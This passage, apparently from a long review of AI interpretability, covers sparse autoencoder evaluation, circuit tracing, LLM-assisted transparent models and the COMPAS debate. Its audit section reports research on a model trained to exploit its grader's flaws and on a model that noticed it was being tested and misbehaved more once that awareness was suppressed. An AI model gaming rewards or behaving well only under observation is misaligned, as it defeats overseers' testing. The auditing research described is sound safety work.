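Many papers report the share of the variation in the activations that an autoencoder reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this number can be nearly meaningless. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a few enormous values cause between 70% and 99.9% of the variation to lie along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it does badly on everything else. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variation and the autoencoder gets it right, then

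$$\text{error outside the direction}\approx\frac{\text{reported error}}{1-w}$$

If the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variation (w = 0.99), a reported error of 0.3% means that the autoencoder misses 30% of the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a related mismatch in a smaller Qwen model. Their autoencoders explained a substantial share of the variation almost everywhere in the network. But replacing activations in layers 2 to 4 worsened the model's predictions noticeably more than replacing those in the first two layers or the deeper ones, a difference that a single average for the whole model would hide.

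Delisle and Tan also trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. They ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features, which an analyst would look at first, had no counterpart in a second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The Rashomon effect also occurs among explanations. Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations equally well using different features, and their scores do not show which one, if either, describes the model's own computation.

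The problem is partly fixable. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The two Gemma models they tested had little of the problem to begin with. But across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features recurred even after the fix.

### Random baselines and a practical test

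Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

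Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move only within about 37 degrees of where they started. The restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones, on whether a feature's description predicts when it is active, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

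Trained autoencoders do better than fully random ones on some measures. The scores closest to theirs generally come from the softer version, which can still learn a good deal. With fully random directions, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. Even so, a feature may have a sensible description and pass the standard tests without being one the model uses.

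Another way to judge the features is to test whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The test set contained new kinds of jailbreak. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations.

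The linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even under the new disguises. No single autoencoder feature could do this even on the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new test set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmful intent.

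The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and gave research on them lower priority. It did find one use for them, which was exposing a flaw in the training data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, so a detector could have told them apart without recognizing harm. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

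The linear probe can flag harmful requests, but that does not make it a better explanation of the model. It is a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed numbers, and it does not show how the model handles those requests or whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A company that only needs to flag harmful requests may still prefer the probe.

### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tries to reconstruct the steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

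1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates what the model's neurons *do* at each layer, where an autoencoder reproduces the activations at one point. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all the later ones.
2. They substitute these features for the neurons, which gives a replacement model.
3. For one particular prompt, they correct the replacement model with error terms that supply whatever the features miss. They also fix its attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model looks at, to those of the original.
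4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, as the feature's strength times the weight of the connection. A feature with strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
5. They remove the least important features and connections from the resulting graph, and group similar features by hand.
6. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

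*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

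This is a good test because the graph predicted a specific new answer. If the researchers had shown only that suppressing some features disrupted the original answer, many other explanations would have remained possible.

The replacement model is a poor copy when it runs without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest version for a small 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate over all text was probably higher. But Rudin considers even an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time untrustworthy. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, against 11.5% for the small model).

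With the error terms from step 3, the replacement model matches every output exactly, because those terms are defined to make up any difference. Ameisen and colleagues state that this match does not guarantee that the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original. The error terms themselves have no interpretation. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

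Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that responds to the text following "(b)". It did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, which is what the question tested.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, so researchers outside Anthropic can test it too.

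### What interventions can establish

Defenders of these methods can reply that ProPublica had only COMPAS's scores, while Anthropic's researchers have the model itself. The researchers can test a claim about the model's mechanism by predicting how a change to one internal quantity will affect the output, then making the change and running the model again. A regression on a fixed table of scores can't test a claim this way.

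The reply is largely right, but an intervention can mislead too. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, removing a single autoencoder feature can raise perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by 17%. Delisle and Tan attribute this rise to how one autoencoder happened to divide up the activations, rather than to the feature's importance to GPT-2. Several features jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and their other components cancel out, so removing one of them damages the reconstruction. Another autoencoder would divide the activations differently.

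A feature's description can also be wrong even when the feature has a real effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of features handles the last digit and another the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues also report that they mislabeled several arithmetic features when they looked only at example texts. They could correct these labels because they could check every two-digit sum, but no one can check every case that a feature labeled "deception" might cover.

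The replacement model also predicts the effects of a disturbance less reliably as they spread through the network. When the researchers disturbed it and the original model in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over more layers.

The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a failure that closely resembles Rudin's example about race. In a small artificial model with known workings, a cross-layer transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of direct, one-step effects. It matched the model's behavior but misdescribed how the model produced it. The penalty that keeps features sparse can encourage this error. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and comes from a one-week project.

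If the bias is general, a graph is more likely to omit a real middle step than to show a false one, so a graph without a middle step is weak evidence that the model took a shortcut. The Dallas graph is more credible because it shows a middle step despite the bias and because the California experiment supports it.

### Use in audits

An auditor can find something wrong with a model without understanding all of it. Smith and colleagues report negative results, but still say that a decent approximation may be enough to investigate a strange failure or to detect that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

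In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Autoencoder features helped, but so did searching the training data by meaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors access than for any one method.

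Anthropic used evidence from inside a model when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to the model's system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model). In some safety tests the model wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behavior might not have carried over to real use. The researchers looked for internal representations connected with the idea of being tested, suppressed them and ran tests again. In some conditions the model then misbehaved more often.

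Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness, which is that a system can behave differently when it detects an examination. A test based only on outputs cannot easily rule that out, but an intervention inside the model at least provides a second source of evidence. That evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers may have missed other representations of being tested, and suppressing the ones they found could have affected the model in ways unrelated to testing.

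### Which objections carry over

Rudin's central objection applies more strongly to frontier models than to COMPAS. The explanations omit much of what the model computes, including in some important cases. Circuit tracing improves on older methods in one respect, because its error terms show where in a graph the explanation is incomplete, though not where a feature is mislabeled.

The objection that an explanation may give the wrong reasons carries over only in part. It was decisive against treating ProPublica's regression as an account of the COMPAS formula, because nobody outside the company could test whether the account was right. Researchers with access to a frontier model can test a proposed reason, and some proposed reasons have passed demanding tests. But this helps only people with that access. A defendant who received a graph of a commercial model's reasoning would depend on the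 company as much as one who receives a COMPAS score.

Rudin also argues that people need to know which factors a model omits. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and some may not know this. A transparent model would make the omission obvious. An attribution graph cannot, because a factor missing from the graph may be hidden in an error term or in the attention patterns. Changing the charge in the prompt and running the model again is a better check and requires no interpretability method, but the result applies only to the prompts tested.

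Rudin also objects that a black box with an explanation gives people two models to troubleshoot, and this objection applies fully to frontier models. When an autoencoder feature looks alarming, the fault may be in the language model, the autoencoder or the label, and the GPT-2 result shows how easily an analyst could blame the wrong one.

These faults matter less when developers are looking for problems than when someone has to justify a decision. If a graph suggests a dangerous mechanism, developers can test it, and they lose some time if the lead is false. But a court that relied on a graph to justify detaining someone could take away that person's freedom for a false reason. Existing methods are therefore useful for auditing frontier models before release, but they cannot supply the reasons that a defendant, patient or loan applicant is owed for a decision about them.

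## Can an advanced model be used to build a transparent one?

A court or hospital that must give the actual reasons for a prediction can use a language model to prepare the data or help write the rules, and a small, readable model to make the prediction. In one of the two main versions of this arrangement, the language model is used only during training, so anyone who has the finished model has everything that produces the prediction. In the other, the language model also processes every new case, so the first stage stays opaque.

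### Help during training only

Aug-Linear, a method that Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) describe in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, classifies a text by adding up weights for its words and short phrases. A language model turns each phrase x<sub>i</sub> into a list of numbers φ(x<sub>i</sub>), and training learns one set of weights w for all of them:

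$$\text{score} = \beta + \sum_i w\cdot\varphi(x_i)$$

Each product w·φ(x<sub>i</sub>) is a single number, so the developers can store these numbers in a dictionary and discard the language model. In a movie review, "not" might count −0.3, "bad" −0.9 and "not bad" +1.6, for a total of +0.4. Aug-Linear can work out a sensible weight for a phrase it has never seen, whereas ordinary phrase-counting models can learn weights only for phrases that occur often enough in the training data. When trained only on one- and two-word phrases, Aug-Linear gave three-word phrases weights that had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for a phrase-counting model trained on three-word phrases.

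The table gives accuracy on four datasets. The black box is BERT, an early language model, after further training on each dataset.

| Dataset | Phrase counts | Aug-Linear | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Movie reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Movie reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 83.0% | 87.7% | 92.9% |

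Aug-Linear closes about half the gap between phrase counts and BERT. Its phrase descriptions came from the same trained BERT, so the remaining five-point gap mostly reflects the accuracy lost by scoring phrases separately and adding up the scores. A newer black-box model would probably widen the gap. The paper also reports that Aug-Linear beat GPT-3 on two of the datasets, but this is weak evidence because GPT-3 was given no training examples.

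Anyone can check how Aug-Linear scored one sentence, but reading the whole model is much harder, since a version with three-word phrases stores roughly 100,000 weights. The developers can also use Aug-Linear for the half of the texts on which it is most confident and send the rest to BERT, with a loss of only about half a point of accuracy. But the people whose cases go to BERT, which are the difficult ones, then get no readable reasons.

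A companion method, Aug-Tree, builds decision trees. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. A standard algorithm picks a phrase to split on, such as "not good". GPT-3 generates 100 similar phrases, and the algorithm drops any that make the split worse. The final split might test whether a review contains "not good", "bad", "poor" or "dull". These trees were easier to store than Aug-Linear models but less accurate.

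### Rules written by a language model

A newer method has the language model write the rules itself. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, call it CLIPPER:

1. An algorithm draws up to 100 past cases with known outcomes, favoring those that the rules so far get wrong.
2. A language model reads them and writes one rule as a short piece of Python code.
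3. The algorithm tests the rule on all the training cases. If p is the weighted share of cases that fit the rule and have the outcome, and q the share that fit it and do not, the rule gets a weight of about ½ ln(p/q). With p = 0.30 and q = 0.10, the weight is 0.55.
4. If the rule helps, the algorithm keeps it. It then gives more importance to the cases that remain wrong, and the process repeats.

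To make a prediction, a computer adds up a constant and the weights of the rules that fit the case, then checks whether the total is positive. This step doesn't use a language model. The finished models typically had between 5 and 14 rules, though a single rule can contain several conditions.

With 1,200 training cases from the Broward County COMPAS data, the best version of CLIPPER was right 68.2% of the time. SLIPPER, the 1999 rule learner it is based on, reached 67.1%, and CORELS reached 65.2%. CORELS ran with a limited search and with ages grouped into four bands, so it could probably have done better. CLIPPER was compared mostly with other rule and tree learners, so the results don't show how close it comes to the accuracy of the best black box. A small gain is to be expected when chance decides much of the outcome.

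The language model helped much more with text. Across five sets of messages and reviews, with 750 training examples each, CLIPPER was wrong 14.8% of the time, SLIPPER 26.0% and the best of the other tree learners 21.3%. But on single sentences from movie reviews, CLIPPER was right about 75% of the time, while GPT-3 had reached 90.5% on a similar dataset (SST2) by classifying the sentences directly. The model that writes CLIPPER's rules would very likely do better if it also classified the sentences directly.

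Kumar and colleagues attribute the gains to the language model's background knowledge. When they replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless labels, the average error on eight tabular datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. That fits their explanation, but it could also mean that the model had memorized these well-known datasets during training. But they found that CLIPPER kept its lead on a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended.

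Background knowledge can also include prejudice. A rule that penalizes a neighborhood would at least be visible in the code, so a lawyer could object to it.

### Agents that search for readable models

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of readable model. The agents repeatedly rewrote a program, tested it on 65 tabular datasets, and kept what worked. The goal was a model that predicted numbers accurately and that a language model could understand from its printed description. The researchers measured understanding by asking GPT-4o questions such as what the model would predict for a given input.

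One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, had an average accuracy rank of 0.19, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, compared with 0.16 for TabPFN-2.5, the strongest black box in the comparison. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the questions about HingeEBM and 17% of those about TabPFN. On its face, HingeEBM comes close to being interpretable without losing accuracy.

HingeEBM prints a simple linear equation but predicts with a more complicated formula. The equation is therefore an after-the-fact explanation, with the same weakness that Rudin criticizes, although here anyone can inspect the real formula too. Some of the other models' printed descriptions included the answers to the test questions, which the researchers discovered by using new questions. Nobody tested whether people could understand the models. Every dataset had at most 1,000 rows, so the near-tie may not hold on larger ones.

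### Turning a text into answered questions

Some information in a text is too varied for phrases or code to capture. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), Benara, Singh and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each passage, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" The answers to each question form a column of ones and zeros, and a weighted sum of the columns gives the prediction. This is a concept bottleneck in which the questions are the concepts, and nobody has to label the training data by hand.

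The test was to predict brain activity in three people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and a standard procedure selected the useful ones. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. This was 26% better than an established readable model with 985 features, 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best model based on Meta's LLaMA. For one participant, 29 questions were enough to beat the 985 features. The result shows that questions can compete with opaque features on this task, although the correlations are low for every method.

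The answers can also be wrong. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 other sets of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on a few sets. One of these was "Is the input about math research?", because the models also answered yes for other texts full of numbers. Those models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

Asking each question separately takes a lot of computation. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) instead puts a list of questions into one prompt. This takes less computation, but a language model writes its answers in order, so an early answer can influence later ones. Asking the questions separately would be safer in a high-stakes case.

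### A parole file in twelve answers

In a hypothetical case, a parole board has a 300-page file on a 34-year-old man. A language model uses the file to answer twelve fixed questions, and a published table converts the answers to points.

| Question | Points if yes | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 at release? | +2 | No | 0 |
| Aged 40 or over at release? | −2 | No | 0 |
| Five or more prior arrests? | +2 | Yes | +2 |
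| Any arrest before age 18? | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| Ever returned to prison for breaking parole? | +1 | No | 0 |
| Found guilty of violence in prison in the past two years? | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| Drug use recorded in the past year? | +1 | No | 0 |
| Completed a treatment or training program? | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| Confirmed place to live? | −1 | No | 0 |
| Written job offer? | −1 | No | 0 |
| Relative or sponsor willing to help? | −1 | Yes | −1 |
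| Accepts responsibility for the offense? | −1 | No | 0 |

His total is 3. If the risk of rearrest is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(total − 2)</sup>), it comes to 73%.

He can check the arithmetic, and he can see that his race and neighborhood earn no points directly. He can also check most of the answers if the language model has to cite a page for each "yes". If the cited page records a fight but a later page shows he won his appeal, the two points are removed, and his total falls to 1 and his risk to 27%. A wrong "no" is harder to find because there is no page to cite. If the model overlooked a letter from a landlord, he has to know the letter exists and produce it.

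No single page settles the last question, whether he accepts responsibility, and the language model based its answer on interviews, letters and reports. He can see that the answer made his score one point worse and that a yes would have lowered his risk to 50%, but not why the model answered no. It may have been influenced by how well he writes, or by details that suggest his race or class, which would be concept leakage. The language model was never trained on the outcome, so training didn't reward it for hiding information in its answers, but it can still be biased.

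Small error rates also matter, because if each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all twelve are right in only 54% of files. The board could have people answer the same questions for a few hundred files and compare error rates between groups. It could also change the names and addresses in a file and see whether any answers change. Singh, Inala and colleagues likewise see a benefit in splitting an explanation into many calls to a language model, because people can audit each call separately.

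For some questions, the board doesn't need an opaque model to read the file. Kumar and colleagues had CLIPPER write code to extract values such as age, weight and heart rate from patients' notes. The values the code returned were correct 96% of the time, and it found 91% of the values it was meant to extract. Similar code might find dates and arrest counts in a parole file if the documents state them in consistent ways. The board could then use the language model only for questions that require judgment, or drop those questions and measure how much accuracy they had added. None of these studies used parole files, so we don't know how much accuracy the board would lose.

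### Asking the language model for the prediction

A board might skip the points and ask the language model whether the man will reoffend. Few studies seem to have tested this. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) cites three earlier papers that tried it on the COMPAS data and reports a larger comparison. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years.

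The language models did no better than COMPAS or the non-expert online workers Dressel and Farid had recruited. On average they were within two percentage points of COMPAS, and they predicted too many new crimes. Mallari and colleagues did not include a logistic regression. But a regression beat COMPAS by three points when Lin and colleagues compared the two, also on 1,000 Broward defendants, so it would probably have beaten the language models too. The language models were given no training examples, and the prompt did not ask them to reason before answering. Models from 2026 might do better, though noise in the outcome limits how much.

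In the experiment, adding a photo to the defendant's description also changed the predictions, even when the photo was a blank placeholder, which could not happen with a points score.

There is little other evidence. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), language models were given 50 COMPAS cases with known outcomes before each prediction, and the largest models were slightly less fair than COMPAS on the measure used. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions of recidivism added nothing to the information already in the court data. But that information barely predicted recidivism either, so there may have been little predictive signal to find.

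Replacing simple scores with language models would also be a big change in practice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that advanced machine learning seems rare in real crime risk assessment. The PSA, a widely known pretrial score, apparently uses nine factors with rounded weights from a logistic regression.

A language model that explains its predictions does not solve the problem. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026), one language-model agent writes explanations, another uses them to predict, and a third revises the process. Li reports that this improves accuracy. But because a language model still makes the prediction, a customer, unlike the man with the parole file, cannot work out the result from the explanation.

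### Where this route is open

The approach needs a defined outcome, a short output and enough past cases with known outcomes. Parole, credit and many medical risk scores meet these conditions, as does sorting messages or documents into a few categories. The approach can also help people oversee AI. Kumar and colleagues describe how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving AI agents. The investigators worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns that classified messages. Language models could have classified the messages directly, but they had tended to describe the agents' behavior too charitably.

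Some tasks with short outputs are still hard. Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict which of 55 medical calculators a patient's note called for. Even with more than 3,000 training notes, CLIPPER was right less than 30% of the time, and SLIPPER did only slightly better.

Using an advanced model to build a transparent one does not work for open-ended writing. A legal memorandum has no single outcome to predict, and a list of answers about the case would not replace its argument. The method also fails for an agent that must decide what to try next while repairing software. Developers can still give particular decisions, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent, to a transparent model, but the opaque model would make all the others.

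## What is gained if interpretability has a price?

In Broward County, a readable model lost no measurable accuracy, so even a small benefit was enough to justify it. On harder tasks, interpretable models have been less accurate or needed more compute. A concept bottleneck lost 2.4 points of accuracy on bird photographs, AsymMirai lost 0.05 of AUC in breast cancer screening, and weight-sparse language models needed at least 100 times the compute. A hospital or developer that accepts these drawbacks needs to know what it gets in return. In criminal justice, the main claims are that people who can follow a model can catch errors in its inputs, contest its results, add facts that it lacks and find faults in its data.

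### The benefits claimed in criminal justice

According to Rudin, a COMPAS score requires more than 130 entries, and typing errors in them seem to be common. If each entry is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

Typing errors can decide who gets bail, so two people with identical histories may be treated differently because a clerk mistyped an entry on one of their forms. A model with fewer inputs reduces this risk. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, a COMPAS form with 137 entries has about a 75% chance of containing at least one error. The Broward rule list needs only sex, age and the number of prior offenses, which lowers that chance to about 3%.

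The 73% overstates the harm, though. The company disputes how many entries affect the risk scores, and if only 26 do, the figure is 23%. One wrong answer among 26 may also barely change a score, while a wrong count of prior offenses can reverse the rule list's prediction. And the improvement comes from having fewer inputs, so a secret formula with three inputs would have it too. Transparency instead lets people see whether a particular mistake mattered.

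That helps most when someone contests a decision. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described such a case in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). A New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, whom COMPAS had rated a high risk. One answer on his form was wrong, but because COMPAS's maker keeps the weights secret, he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score. With a published points score, he could have calculated the difference himself.

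A published rule is still a weaker justification than it looks. In a comment on *The AI/ML Wars*, an Error Statistics blog post about black boxes, a reader points out that rule lists and decision trees often change when the training data change slightly. This happened when CORELS learned ten lists from overlapping parts of the Broward County data. For a 24-year-old man with two prior offenses, most of the lists predict no arrest, but about three in ten predict arrest. He can see from each list exactly how it produces its prediction, but not why the court should use that list instead of another that is about as accurate.

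Rudin also expects judges to allow for facts that a readable score visibly leaves out, and judges do depart from scores. *Man and machine* describes the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, which tested the PSA, the pretrial score with nine factors. The PSA's scoring rules are public, and the judges were free to add what they knew. Those who received the score followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Across 1,891 cases, they did not differ significantly from judges who worked without it in how often they released people who reoffended or restricted people who would not have reoffended. The trial had no opaque score for comparison, so it cannot show whether readability helped.

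Whether extra facts improve a decision seems to depend on the judge. The same review reports that Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some of the 62 judges they studied beat the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The review also cites Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who found that judges give the current charge too much weight and so treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge is serious. This is a problem for Rudin's argument, because the seriousness of the current crime is the fact that users of COMPAS are supposed to add.

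The evidence that interpretable models help people find faults in data comes mainly from Rudin's own experience with New York's power grid. In the AIhub interview, Rudin recalls starting with a black box that recommended repairs that made no sense. When the engineers saw simple models instead, they could point out what was wrong with the models and the data. The people who benefited were experts with time to study a model during its development, unlike a judge with a full docket.

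### Do people use transparent models better?

The best-known test is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), a series of four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The participants, who had no special expertise, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of its inputs. Some saw a version with two inputs and others a version with eight. Half saw the formula and half saw only the model's output. The researchers built the versions to give the same predictions for the apartments they compared, so only the presentation differed.

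In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The table shows the averages for ten ordinary apartments.

| Model as shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
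| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the short formula understood the model best, in that they could best predict its output. They did not follow it more closely, although copying it would have made their errors smaller. Seeing the formula with eight inputs did not help people predict the output.

The last apartment was chosen so that the model would misprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula could see that figure, yet their estimates stayed closer to the model's mistaken price than those of people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The differences among the four groups were not trivial, with average estimates ranging from $1.25 million to $1.48 million.

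A second experiment, with lower prices more typical of the United States, gave the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimate of every apartment's price before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer did any harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in a fourth experiment they showed half the participants a message that flagged unusual apartments. Participants who saw the message corrected the model more, and the visible formula made no difference to them, but it again did harm among those who didn't see the message.

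So a simple change to the procedure can remove the harm. But none of the four experiments found that a visible formula made people *better* at catching the mistake, which is the benefit that would justify accepting lower accuracy. Professional appraisers might do better than people recruited online for a flat fee of a few dollars. The experiments also tested people who were shown a model while making a series of estimates, so they provide little evidence about auditors who spend a week looking for faults. Studies of image models, where people often believed wrong predictions that came with explanations, have the same limit.

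### Explanations from language models

Later experiments use explanations that a language model writes for its own answers. Such an explanation gives reasons to believe the answer but doesn't have to describe how the model reached it, so these studies test how readers use the reasons they are given, not what they gain from an interpretable model.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with an AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation and used problems they were unlikely to be able to solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In both studies, half of the AI's answers were wrong.

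| Task | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| | The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| | Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

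On the factual questions, explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, participants were correct 45% of the time with the bare answer, 48% with an explanation and 53% with links alone. Contradictions within an explanation inadvertently helped people reject wrong answers. They accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

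In Palod and colleagues' study, the reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. Their conclusion that reasoning texts persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct therefore seems too strong. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than roughly 14 points could be chance, including the apparent advantage of arguments for and against.

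Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that an AI's explanations greatly improved people's accuracy on one of two tasks. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, where the AI was right 60% of the time, participants who saw only its answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, better than the AI alone, though they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. On visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy, and in a separate experiment with such puzzles, they raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Explanations may have helped on the logic questions because a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question. With only 20 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

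Better models may not give more useful explanations. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well readers can tell from a model's justification whether its answer is right. The most accurate models tended to score worst on this measure. Readers caught 72% of one small model's most deceptive wrong answers before it was trained on human preferences and 60% afterward, perhaps because the training made every answer sound more polished. Most of these readers were language models. In a small human test, 19 students correctly judged answers to mathematics problems 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them.

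A parole experiment shows how hard it is to attribute any improvement to understanding. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal training granted or denied parole to invented candidates based on the Broward records. When they saw charts of how biased the AI's advice might be, their decisions showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone. But the charts were randomly generated, so people became fairer without learning anything true about a model. A reminder to watch for bias may have been enough. The charts were also only marginally better than balanced advice without them.

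### The case for reliability first

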